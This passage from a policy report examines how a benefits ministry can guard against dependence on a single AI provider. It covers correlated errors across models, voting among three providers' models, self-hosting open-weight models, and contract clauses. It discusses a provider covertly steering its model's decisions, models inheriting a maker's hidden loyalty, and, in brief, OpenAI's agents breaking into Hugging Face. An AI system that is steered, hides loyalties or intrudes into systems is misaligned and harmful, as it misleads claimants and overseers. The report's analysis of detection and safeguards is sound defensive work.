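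The cheapest arrangement is a tested spare, a model from another provider that is ready to take over. Testing it on 2,000 closed claims a month would cost $12,000 a year. A spare doesn't help anyone notice tampering, but if it reduces the switching time from nine months to one, it removes almost nine tenths of the backlog that a sudden cut-off would cause. The spare only works if provider B has agreed to accept the extra load. There is a precedent in electronics: the US Department of Defense required at least two plants to be able to make each critical component from the 1960s to the 1980s, according to *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a blog post that gives no source for the claim.

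| Arrangement | Model fees a year | Officials' time | What it does about provider A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split in half | $500,000 | None extra | Halves the number of claims it can alter and reveals a shift in its refusals |
| Vote of three | $1.5 million | None extra | Overrules its model whenever both others are right |
| Second model checks everything | $1 million | $1.5 million to $4.5 million | Sends about 90 per cent of its altered decisions to an official |
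| Second model checks a tenth | $550,000 | $150,000 to $450,000 | Reveals a lasting shift within months but leaves most altered decisions in place |
| Tested spare | $512,000 | None extra | Makes it quicker to leave |

The table leaves out upkeep. Every additional provider needs its own instructions, tests and contract, and staff who know its model's weaknesses. The ministry can avoid some of this work by using one model both to check claims and as a backup. If provider B's model checks a tenth of the live claims every week, staff will know how well it performs before they need it as a replacement.

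### The case against everybody using one model

Researchers who study monoculture often compare it to farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who remains. If both use the algorithm, they have the same ranking, so the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up.

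Let U be the average quality of a hire. U_A and U_H stand for the firm that chooses first, using the algorithm (A) or its own human judgement (H). U_AH stands for the firm that chooses second, when the first used the algorithm and the second its own judgement, and U_AA and U_HH follow the same pattern. At a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either list:

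U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The left side is also the total quality of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used their own lists, the total would be U_H + U_HH, which is higher because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, making U_HH greater than U_AH. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, although together they would hire better people without it. The proof also assumes that using a second, independent list is better than reading further down the first one, which is true in some common models of ranking.

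The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a similar kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same person. It divides the observed share of such people by the share expected if failures were unrelated. For example, if three agencies each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants, unrelated errors would lead all three to refuse the same person in 0.1 per cent of cases. If this happens in 1 per cent of cases, the measure is 10.

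Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a foundation model had mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the whole model. Two vendors that build on provider A's model may therefore share fewer mistakes than expected, though provider A can still change both vendors' systems.

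Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the dangers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that the objection from exclusion fails. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate whom the first firm rejects may well be the best one left for the next, even if both firms use the same ranking. They concede that different algorithms would give people more chances if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this assumes more jobs.

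The objection from exclusion still has force when the same person faces several public decisions, such as a benefit claim and its appeal. A ministry doesn't have a fixed number of grants to hand out, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to one. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of valid claims, and all the refused claimants appeal. If a different model with the same error rate but independent errors decides the appeals, about 1 per cent of valid claims fail twice. If the same model decides them in the same way, 10 per cent do.

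Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single system loses information. Independent algorithms hold more information between them than one algorithm of the same quality, and they try more options. If a job centre's only model always recommends the training course that did best in its early records, the centre may never find out that another course is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple choice between two options, a single shared system is more likely to miss the better one in the long run. But in their hiring simulations, a single system that pooled the estimates of all the separate algorithms hired slightly better people than those algorithms did separately. They doubt that such pooling would always be practical.

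They also suggest that bias may be easier to find and remove with one algorithm, because every outcome depends directly on the same ranking. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the algorithms interact and which firm hires first.

All these arguments concern algorithms that make unintended mistakes. Capture is a different harm, because a provider could alter a shared model next month even if the model is now fairer and more accurate than any alternative. The argument about lost information therefore has little bearing on capture. The argument about exclusion is more relevant, because a provider could shut out a particular critic or competitor only if every office that person deals with used its model. The argument that one model is easier to check also applies, but easier checking only helps the ministry detect a change, not undo it or leave the provider. Pooling several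 models could make capture easier if one company ran the pool, so the public body should run it itself.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks. A benefits ministry has no competitor to find the people it overlooks, so someone has to require the ministry to seek a second opinion.

### How often different models make the same mistake

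Engineers ran into the problem of shared errors forty years ago. Some had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of this idea. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Most versions rarely failed in a million test cases, but several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

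Language models have more in common than those programs did, because their makers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

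Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. But the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that buys the best model from each of three providers may therefore get less variety than it expects. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistakes. This is a problem whenever one provider's model checks another's.

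These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer test gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, which was better than 11 of the models but worse than Gemini alone, at 90.5 per cent. On average the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been wrong on only about 2 per cent.

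The models' answers didn't group by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also makes. Some of the shared failures came from missing information. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models hadn't received or a court ruling too recent for them to know. A ministry can prevent such failures by giving every model the same complete file.

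*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even closer match in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the chances of 568 events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. This figure calls for caution because Spiro defines each error as the forecast minus the actual outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

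### The dispute over measurement

Jo, Garg and Raghavan question how much of this agreement is excessive in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). Suppose two models never fail on the easy half of a set of questions and fail independently on 20 per cent of the hard half. Each is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions, and both are wrong on 2 per cent (half of 0.2 × 0.2). That is twice the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent across the whole set, although neither model has influenced the other.

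When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the two sets of answers that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity, because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when the team compared them only with each other, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The similarity became visible once the team added other companies' models.

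A ministry that wants to hold a vote doesn't need to settle this dispute. If two models are wrong on the same claim, the vote fails whether they share a bias or the claim was hard. The ministry also can't use the figures of 60 and 87 per cent directly, because they measure which wrong answer the models chose. In a yes-or-no case there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The ministry has to measure how often the models are wrong on the same claim, which it can do by running all the candidates on closed claims that officials decided without a model.

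Shared errors may be hard to remove. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, shows how several models can fail together because of what their training data lacks. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in 10,000, this probability is 37 per cent for a sample of 10,000 and 5 per cent for a sample of 30,000. Every model trained on a sample without the group may misjudge its members, and in the worst case only more data will help. A third provider whose model learned from the same text adds little protection for these claimants, but closed claims from the ministry's own archive might add more.

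The similarity may also start early in training. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text and later teach it to follow instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, taught a small open-weight model to write metaphors without showing it any about time, and it still favoured comparing time to a river. One training example could strengthen a comparison the model already favoured, but the researchers had to include an example comparing time to a sandwich several times before the model learned it. If base models already contain such preferences, a provider may find it hard to remove them later. But the study measured repetition within individual models on creative tasks, so it offers only a hint about why different companies' models make the same errors.

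### A different provider may mean a different policy

Models can share errors on questions that have a right answer and still interpret the same text differently. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same instructions and asked how far AI policies dealt with five subjects: national security, safety, civil rights, competition between companies, and economic resilience. Grok put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single subject per bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several aims.

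One of the texts was a Biden-era rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI. Given the same checklist, ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's requirements for cybersecurity, compliance and audits, while Grok treated it mainly as a rule about exports. The pattern held for 91 model policies and 883 other documents. The article is the researchers' own summary. They say they can't tell whether training, system prompts or something else caused the differences, and they warn that an update from the same provider could change how a model interprets a policy.

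Replacing a ministry's AI provider can change policy without anyone deciding to. One model might interpret "unable to work" as unable to do any job, and another as unable to do the claimant's previous job. If the ministry splits claims between the two at random, people in the same situation could get different answers on the same day. A backup model that took over during an emergency could reject thousands of claims that the old model would have accepted.

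The ministry should therefore run the same closed claims through both models before it needs the second one. Where the models differ, officials can decide which reading the law supports and write it into both models' instructions. This also makes manipulation easier to recognise, because once officials have settled what "unable to work" means, a provider can't plausibly describe a later shift as a reasonable difference in interpretation.

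### What a vote of three achieves

Suppose three models from different providers vote on yes-or-no claims, and each is wrong on 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote is then wrong on 2.8 per cent of claims. Now suppose that all three fail together on 6 per cent of claims and independently on the rest. To be wrong on 10 per cent overall, each model must be wrong on 4 of the other 94 per cent, a rate q of about 4.3 per cent. The vote is wrong on

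0.06 + 0.94 × (3q² − 2q³) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 per cent of claims. Using three models instead of one now prevents about half as many mistakes as it would if their errors were independent.

Suppose provider A tries to capture the system by making its model give the wrong answer on certain claims, while the other two providers are honest. If the ministry used only provider A, it would get all of these claims wrong. In a vote, it gets a claim wrong only if at least one of the honest models is also wrong. If the honest models' errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If they share errors as before, the chance is lower, at about 14 per cent, because their mistakes fall on the same claims more often, which leaves more claims on which both are right.

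| Share of claims decided wrongly | Provider A alone | Vote, independent errors | Vote, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 10% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claims that provider A steers | 100% | 19% | 14% |

The studies of shared errors are therefore a good reason not to expect much extra accuracy from a vote among providers' models, but shared errors weaken the vote far less as a defence against capture by one dishonest company.

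That defence is weaker if provider A chooses its claims well. It can buy access to its rivals' models and find out which kinds of claim they often get wrong, using its own model's mistakes as a rough guide to where to look. On borderline claims that each honest model gets wrong 30 per cent of the time, provider A would win 51 per cent of the votes (1 − 0.7²). Without interference, the vote would be wrong on about 22 per cent of them.

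A vote can also reveal the steering if someone counts how often each model is outvoted by the other two. If errors are independent, each model is normally outvoted on 9.0 per cent of claims. If provider A steers one claim in a hundred, its model is outvoted on 9.7 per cent. The ministry decides about 19,200 claims a week, so the model would be outvoted nearly 140 more times than usual, while chance typically changes the weekly count by about 40. Staff could notice the increase within a week or two, though the count wouldn't show whether the steering was deliberate.

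These protections fail if one company controls two of the three votes. Two of the ministry's first three vendors resell provider A's model, so a vote among them would have given provider A a permanent majority. A government that could order two of the providers to alter their models would have the same power. The software that counts the votes has to run on the ministry's own machines, since a provider that hosts it could change the result without altering any model. Each model should also get the original letters and medical reports, because a shared document reader could give all three the same false information.

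## Running open-weight models on public infrastructure

When three providers' models vote on every claim, each provider can still change or retire its model. A ministry can prevent this for one of the three models by downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines the ministry controls. The ministry must then do most of the provider's work itself, including the tedious and expensive parts.

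### What the public body gains

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the model's files. Staff can check every morning whether the files have changed by comparing their cryptographic hash with the one recorded when they accepted the model. An API customer has to infer changes from the model's answers. The ministry also writes the whole system prompt and runs its own filters and routing, so the model's maker cannot alter them.

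If a new model performs badly, staff can reload the old model's files the same day. The files have no retirement date, and the maker can't cut off the ministry's access. Auditors don't have to negotiate for access either. They can test the model as often as they like and study its internal activity. They can also rerun a disputed decision a year later, provided the ministry has stored the software, instructions and case file along with the weights.

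A public body that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up much of the benefit of running it on public infrastructure. When Anthropic began to limit the use of agent programs such as OpenClaw on its subscriptions in spring 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, offered affected users two ways to switch in *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). They could send their requests to an outside host, which was quickest, or run a smaller model on their own computer. The sample setting for the hosted route selects whichever host is fastest, so a user may not know who is running the model. Renting is still useful in an emergency, because several hosts often offer the same weights and a ministry can move between them without changing models.

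A closed provider can also hand over a fixed copy of its model, as Anthropic does for the Pentagon. The provider then cannot change that copy without the customer knowing, but it still chooses its customers and can let the contract expire.

### What the maker still decides

The maker of an open-weight model chose its training data and which answers to reward. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the effects of those choices, including any hidden loyalty. Having the weights makes more tests possible, but a leading model contains around a trillion numbers, and nobody can read its maker's intentions from them.

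Records of the training would help, but models described as "open" rarely include them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source AI, which also comes with training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

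If the training data is published, any auditor can search it for suspicious examples. With the code and enough computing power, the auditor can also repeat part of the training to check that the published data produced the model.

Some smaller makers publish more. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks them by openness. It gives 89 points each to K2-V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models gets 83.

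Public institutions can also build open-weight models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. A year later, Mozilla still cited it as a model whose makers had published all its weights, data and training code. Its makers have no cloud service or shopping site for the model to favour. But the larger version has about a sixteenth as many weights as Amazon Ergo, a leading American open-weight model, so it will probably do worse on difficult cases. A ministry could try it first on simple work such as sorting letters.

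Public infrastructure also depends on chips from outside suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that switching from Nvidia's chips to AMD's or Intel's can require rewriting a lot of code, and that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Installed chips keep working under an export ban, so a ban mainly threatens repairs and expansion.

Future versions of an open-weight model may not be open, because its maker can stop publishing weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in 2024, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, although Alibaba had published the weights of an earlier Qwen model. Mozilla reports that a major American company, by contrast, returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

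### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap on a different index. He takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it, and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

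| What was compared | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
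| General capability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short cyber tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, and on longer ones about as well as a closed model from the previous November. If open-weight models also lag further behind on longer office tasks, the gap will matter more for agents that work through many steps than for a model that summarises one letter.

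The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may overstate it, because researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look worse than it is.

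For much routine administration, a gap of a few months hardly matters. Mozilla's analysis suggests that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and the invented ministry's staff need about an hour for a claim. The gap matters more when government defends its networks against attackers with newer models, or when an agent has to trace money through hundreds of company accounts. It may also matter for reading building plans or photographs of damage. These rankings are also of little use to an office that works in Finnish or Albanian. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its main index as mostly text-based and in English.

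An office that tests a model carefully and then keeps it will end up much further behind the frontier than the model was at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. It would be about six months behind after four months of testing, and about thirty months behind after two more years of use. A closed model tested for just as long and kept unchanged for two years would end up 28 months behind, so choosing the open-weight model would account for only two of the thirty months.

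### From choosing a model to replacing it

Published rankings can produce a shortlist, but the ministry should choose by running the candidates on its own closed claims. The smallest model that passes is usually the best choice because it needs fewer machines. The memory a model needs is at least

number of weights × bytes per weight

Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes and would fit on a server with eight 180-gigabyte graphics processors, with some room left for the case files. A model with 35 billion weights at half a byte each needs about 18 gigabytes, and Hugging Face recommends one of this size for a computer with 32 gigabytes. Storing a weight in fewer bytes means rounding it, which can change the decision on a borderline claim, so staff should test the rounded version they will run.

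Next, the ministry has to read the licence, which may forbid certain uses or modifications. Terms can change between versions of a model. Epoch AI's table lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and the later Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted. The ministry should keep a dated copy of the licence for the exact version it downloads.

It should also record where the model came from, including any earlier model it is based on. A model with a national name may be based on a foreign one. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies adapting AI to local languages still mostly start from American open-weight models.

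A ministry can run the model in its own building, in a shared government data centre or in a commercial cloud, though a commercial cloud operator can still stop the service. The ministry should also control the agent platform, because holding the weights doesn't protect the platform's approval steps and logs. A model doesn't need the internet to read a benefit claim, so staff can block all outgoing connections except those the work requires.

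Before launch, the model needs the same tests as any update from a provider, including a population test if agents will share notes or queues. Staff should also test it on closed cases in which its maker or the maker's home government has an interest.

A model's weights stay the same after launch, but someone has to update its instructions when laws change. The surrounding software also needs security fixes, and the time available to install them is shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. An API provider patches its own servers, but a ministry that hosts a model needs staff who can install fixes within days.

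On the day the model launches, the ministry should set a date for replacing it. It should test possible replacements on closed claims about every six months, and keep the old model at least until claimants can no longer appeal its decisions, because a court may want to know how the model reached them.

### What it might cost

Suppose the hypothetical ministry wants to decide all one million of its claims with its own model. It buys two servers at $400,000 each, one for the work and one in reserve, and uses them for four years. It also employs five specialists at $150,000 each so that someone is always on call.

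| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Servers | $200,000 |
| Power, space and repairs | $60,000 |
| Staff | $750,000 |
| Total | $1,010,000 |

These are assumptions rather than prices from a real project. At 50 cents a claim, an outside provider would charge $500,000. Staff make up about three quarters of the ministry's cost, and that cost barely rises with the number of claims until the servers are full. If F is the fixed yearly cost and p the provider's fee per claim, the ministry breaks even at

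N = F/p

or about 2 million claims. It has only half that many, but several ministries could share the machines and the team.

Protection from a sudden cut-off alone doesn't justify the additional $510,000, since a tested backup model from a second provider costs about $12,000 a year. The ministry would be paying mainly for certainty that nobody outside can change the model. That certainty is worth most where mistakes do the greatest harm, so a government with one shared team could start with child-protection referrals and keep renting models for parking permits.

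### Buying "sovereign AI" from American companies

Many governments hope to gain this kind of control. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. The count doesn't show how many of these systems handle real cases, what they cost to run or how often they are wrong. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions, so two projects called sovereign may protect quite different things.

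Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI sell under this name. They concluded in July 2026 that the offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on these companies, and may deepen it.

| Offer | What a government gains | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's "AI factories", in 25 countries | Machines at home, with open-weight models and tools | Chips and software that are costly to replace |
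| Ordinary cloud with "sovereignty controls" | Data stays in the country, sometimes under the customer's own encryption keys | Ownership and operation of the machines |
| Cloud that a local partner runs | Local operators under local law | The underlying technology |
| Disconnected cloud | A service that can run without outside connections | The underlying technology |
| OpenAI for Countries, with 18 projects | ChatGPT adapted to local needs, sometimes in local data centres | The weights |

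Several of these offers protect data better than they protect decisions made with the models. An encryption key can stop Microsoft from reading stored files, but it doesn't stop the owner of a closed model from retraining it. OpenAI's partners can't inspect or modify the underlying models. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that such an order is possible. Critics question how complete the separation is even for the disconnected clouds.

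Nvidia's offer comes closest to what a ministry needs because it includes both machines and downloadable models. It also makes it harder to switch to another chipmaker later. A government that buys it should at least try its chosen model on a competitor's chips before spending years writing software for Nvidia's.

The Stanford study relies on public announcements and covers only the companies' main programmes. It didn't measure how long any customer would need to leave, so its claim that dependence may deepen is a well-argued judgement. Stanford's institute has taken money from every company in the table except OpenAI, and one of the four authors is a consultant to Google. If anything, these ties make the study's criticism of the companies more credible, but they are a reason to be more careful with its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers.

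An opinion piece on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, is much harsher. It notes that the loudest advocate of sovereign AI is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips these projects have to buy, and argues that no ordinary country can keep up with companies that reportedly spend $500 million on a single training run. That is a good argument against training a rival to GPT-5 from scratch, but a weaker one against a ministry downloading a finished model that needs two servers to run.

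### Misuse of released weights

Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove a model's safeguards. The Firefox attacks show that this danger is real. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, anyone with enough hardware will soon have access to each new ability to attack computers that closed models gain.

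Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right at least about timing, since the attacks in Epoch AI's report worked before users had the fixes.

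A benefits office that downloads a published model gives criminals nothing they didn't already have. A government that pays for a powerful new model could help them by releasing it, so it should test the model for dangerous abilities first. If the model fails, the government could share the weights only among public bodies, though outside researchers then couldn't examine it. A ministry should also keep private any version it has trained on case files, because that version may repeat personal details.

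### Chinese models and a new monoculture

Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A ministry that leaves an American provider may end up with a model from Moonshot or Z.ai. The Chinese government can't withdraw model files the ministry already has, but it may have influenced what the model learned. An asylum office, for instance, should check whether the model treats claims from Chinese dissidents differently from similar claims by people from other countries.

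Governments can test open-weight models without asking the maker. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2 and judged that it probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, though they were significantly weaker than those of the strongest closed American models.

Amazon and Nvidia offer American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models, and the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in November (PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, which matters little to an office that will keep its model for two years. Laws are another reason to have a second model ready. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it, but a later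 ban could make a model illegal to use even though nobody could switch it off.

If every ministry chose the same open-weight model, monoculture would return, and one hidden loyalty could affect every office. Unlike an API provider, though, the model's maker couldn't change every copy overnight. Ministries can keep this advantage by staggering their updates, so that the first office to update can find a fault before the last one installs the new version. A ministry that wants different models for a decision and its appeal should check their origins in the register, because two models with different names may be adaptations of the same one.

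### Who controls the download site

Most open-weight models reach their users through very few websites. When Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, it said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site and had shared at least 3 million models there (UA.News, *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*). Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion, about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*).

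Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. The questions are not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia already makes the leading AI chips and publishes its own models, and in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers. With Hugging Face, Nvidia could supply four layers of the system a ministry builds after leaving its old provider.

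The owner of a download site could remove a model, make competitors' models harder to find, or favour formats that work best on its own chips. It can't change files that a ministry already has, but it could replace a file before the ministry downloads it. Staff should therefore get the file's fingerprint directly from the model's maker, because anyone who can swap a file on the site can also swap the fingerprint displayed next to it.

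The ministry should store the files for its current model and its likely replacement in two places, then restart the whole system with the download site blocked. Some programs, including one for which Hugging Face gives instructions, fetch files from the site when they start, and staff may not discover this until the site is unavailable.

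## Writing the safeguards into contracts and law

A ministry that runs one model itself will probably still rent others, and it will depend on contracts and law to protect it from their providers. A contract can require a provider to announce any edit to a system prompt and to keep the old version running while the ministry decides what to do. It can also give the ministry the right to check for unannounced edits, though it can't physically prevent them.

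### The clauses a ministry needs

Provider A can alter 800,000 of the invented ministry's claims a year, but the ministry buys from vendors and has no contract with provider A. The ministry's terms therefore bind provider A only if each vendor includes them in its own contract with provider A, which procurement lawyers call flowing them down, or if the ministry signs a separate agreement with provider A.

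| Clause | What it has to specify | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | That it covers weights, system prompt, filters, routing and surrounding code; the number of days; the full text of any new prompt; same-day notice for emergencies | Detect |
| Pinned version | The version's name and fingerprint, the prompt and filters that go with it, and the earliest date on which the provider may retire it | Detect, undo |
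| Logs | That the public body owns them, which steps the system must record, and that a copy reaches the public body's own storage every day | Detect, undo |
| Audit access | Who may inspect what, whether without warning, and who decides what they publish | Detect |
| Export | Instructions, tool descriptions, test cases and expected answers, in plain formats, on any day of the contract | Leave |
| Service during a dispute | That the provider keeps working until a court or arbitrator decides, and a complete list of exceptions | Leave |
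| Paid exit period | Its length, its price, and that quality stays the same | Leave |

The time limits should come from the ministry's own measurements. Suppose testing a new version takes four months and switching providers takes nine. If provider A announces that it will retire the old version and the new one fails the tests, the ministry needs the old one for thirteen months after the announcement. A tested spare that cuts the switching time to one month reduces this to five months, and a provider is more likely to accept that.

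An exit period costs little compared with the harm it prevents. At 50 cents a claim, provider A's models cost the ministry about $300,000 over nine months. If provider A charged double during the exit, the extra $300,000 would be just over 1 per cent of the $26 million it would cost to decide the backlog by hand.

The dispute clause needs a list of exceptions because some providers forbid certain uses. If the provider has to name those uses before the ministry signs, it can't add a new prohibition during a price dispute. An export order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline would still override the clause, because no contract can make a provider disobey its own government.

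The contract should also make the company that hid a change pay for reopening the affected decisions. If a change went unnoticed for half a year, the ministry would have to review 400,000 claims. At ten to thirty minutes per claim and $50 an hour, the review would cost between $3.3 million and $10 million, while provider A's models bring in only about $400,000 a year. A small vendor could go bankrupt before paying, so the ministry should ask for a guarantee from the provider itself.

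The export clause is the hardest to write. Garland argues that nobody can yet specify portability for AI in a contract, because nobody has defined what it would mean to move a finished system from one provider to another. E-mail passes freely between companies because an open standard existed in 1982, before any seller was large enough to block it. AI has no such standard, which is a good reason not to rely on a clause that only demands "interoperability". The ministry can still define the parts it would need to rebuild an agent with another provider, and most of them are ordinary text.

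### The US government's clause for language models

The US General Services Administration (GSA), the agency behind the OneGov deals, issued a clause of this kind on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that GSA could use the clause immediately because it issued it as a deviation from its regulations. GSA can rescind the clause until formal rulemaking makes it permanent.

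The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools when the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it. It overrides the seller's terms of service where they conflict, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out the main deadlines. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a model. If the model's provider announces that it will retire a version, the contractor must pass this on within five business days and must use its best efforts to provide access to the successor. A contractor that learns it has materially violated the clause must report the violation within 72 hours.

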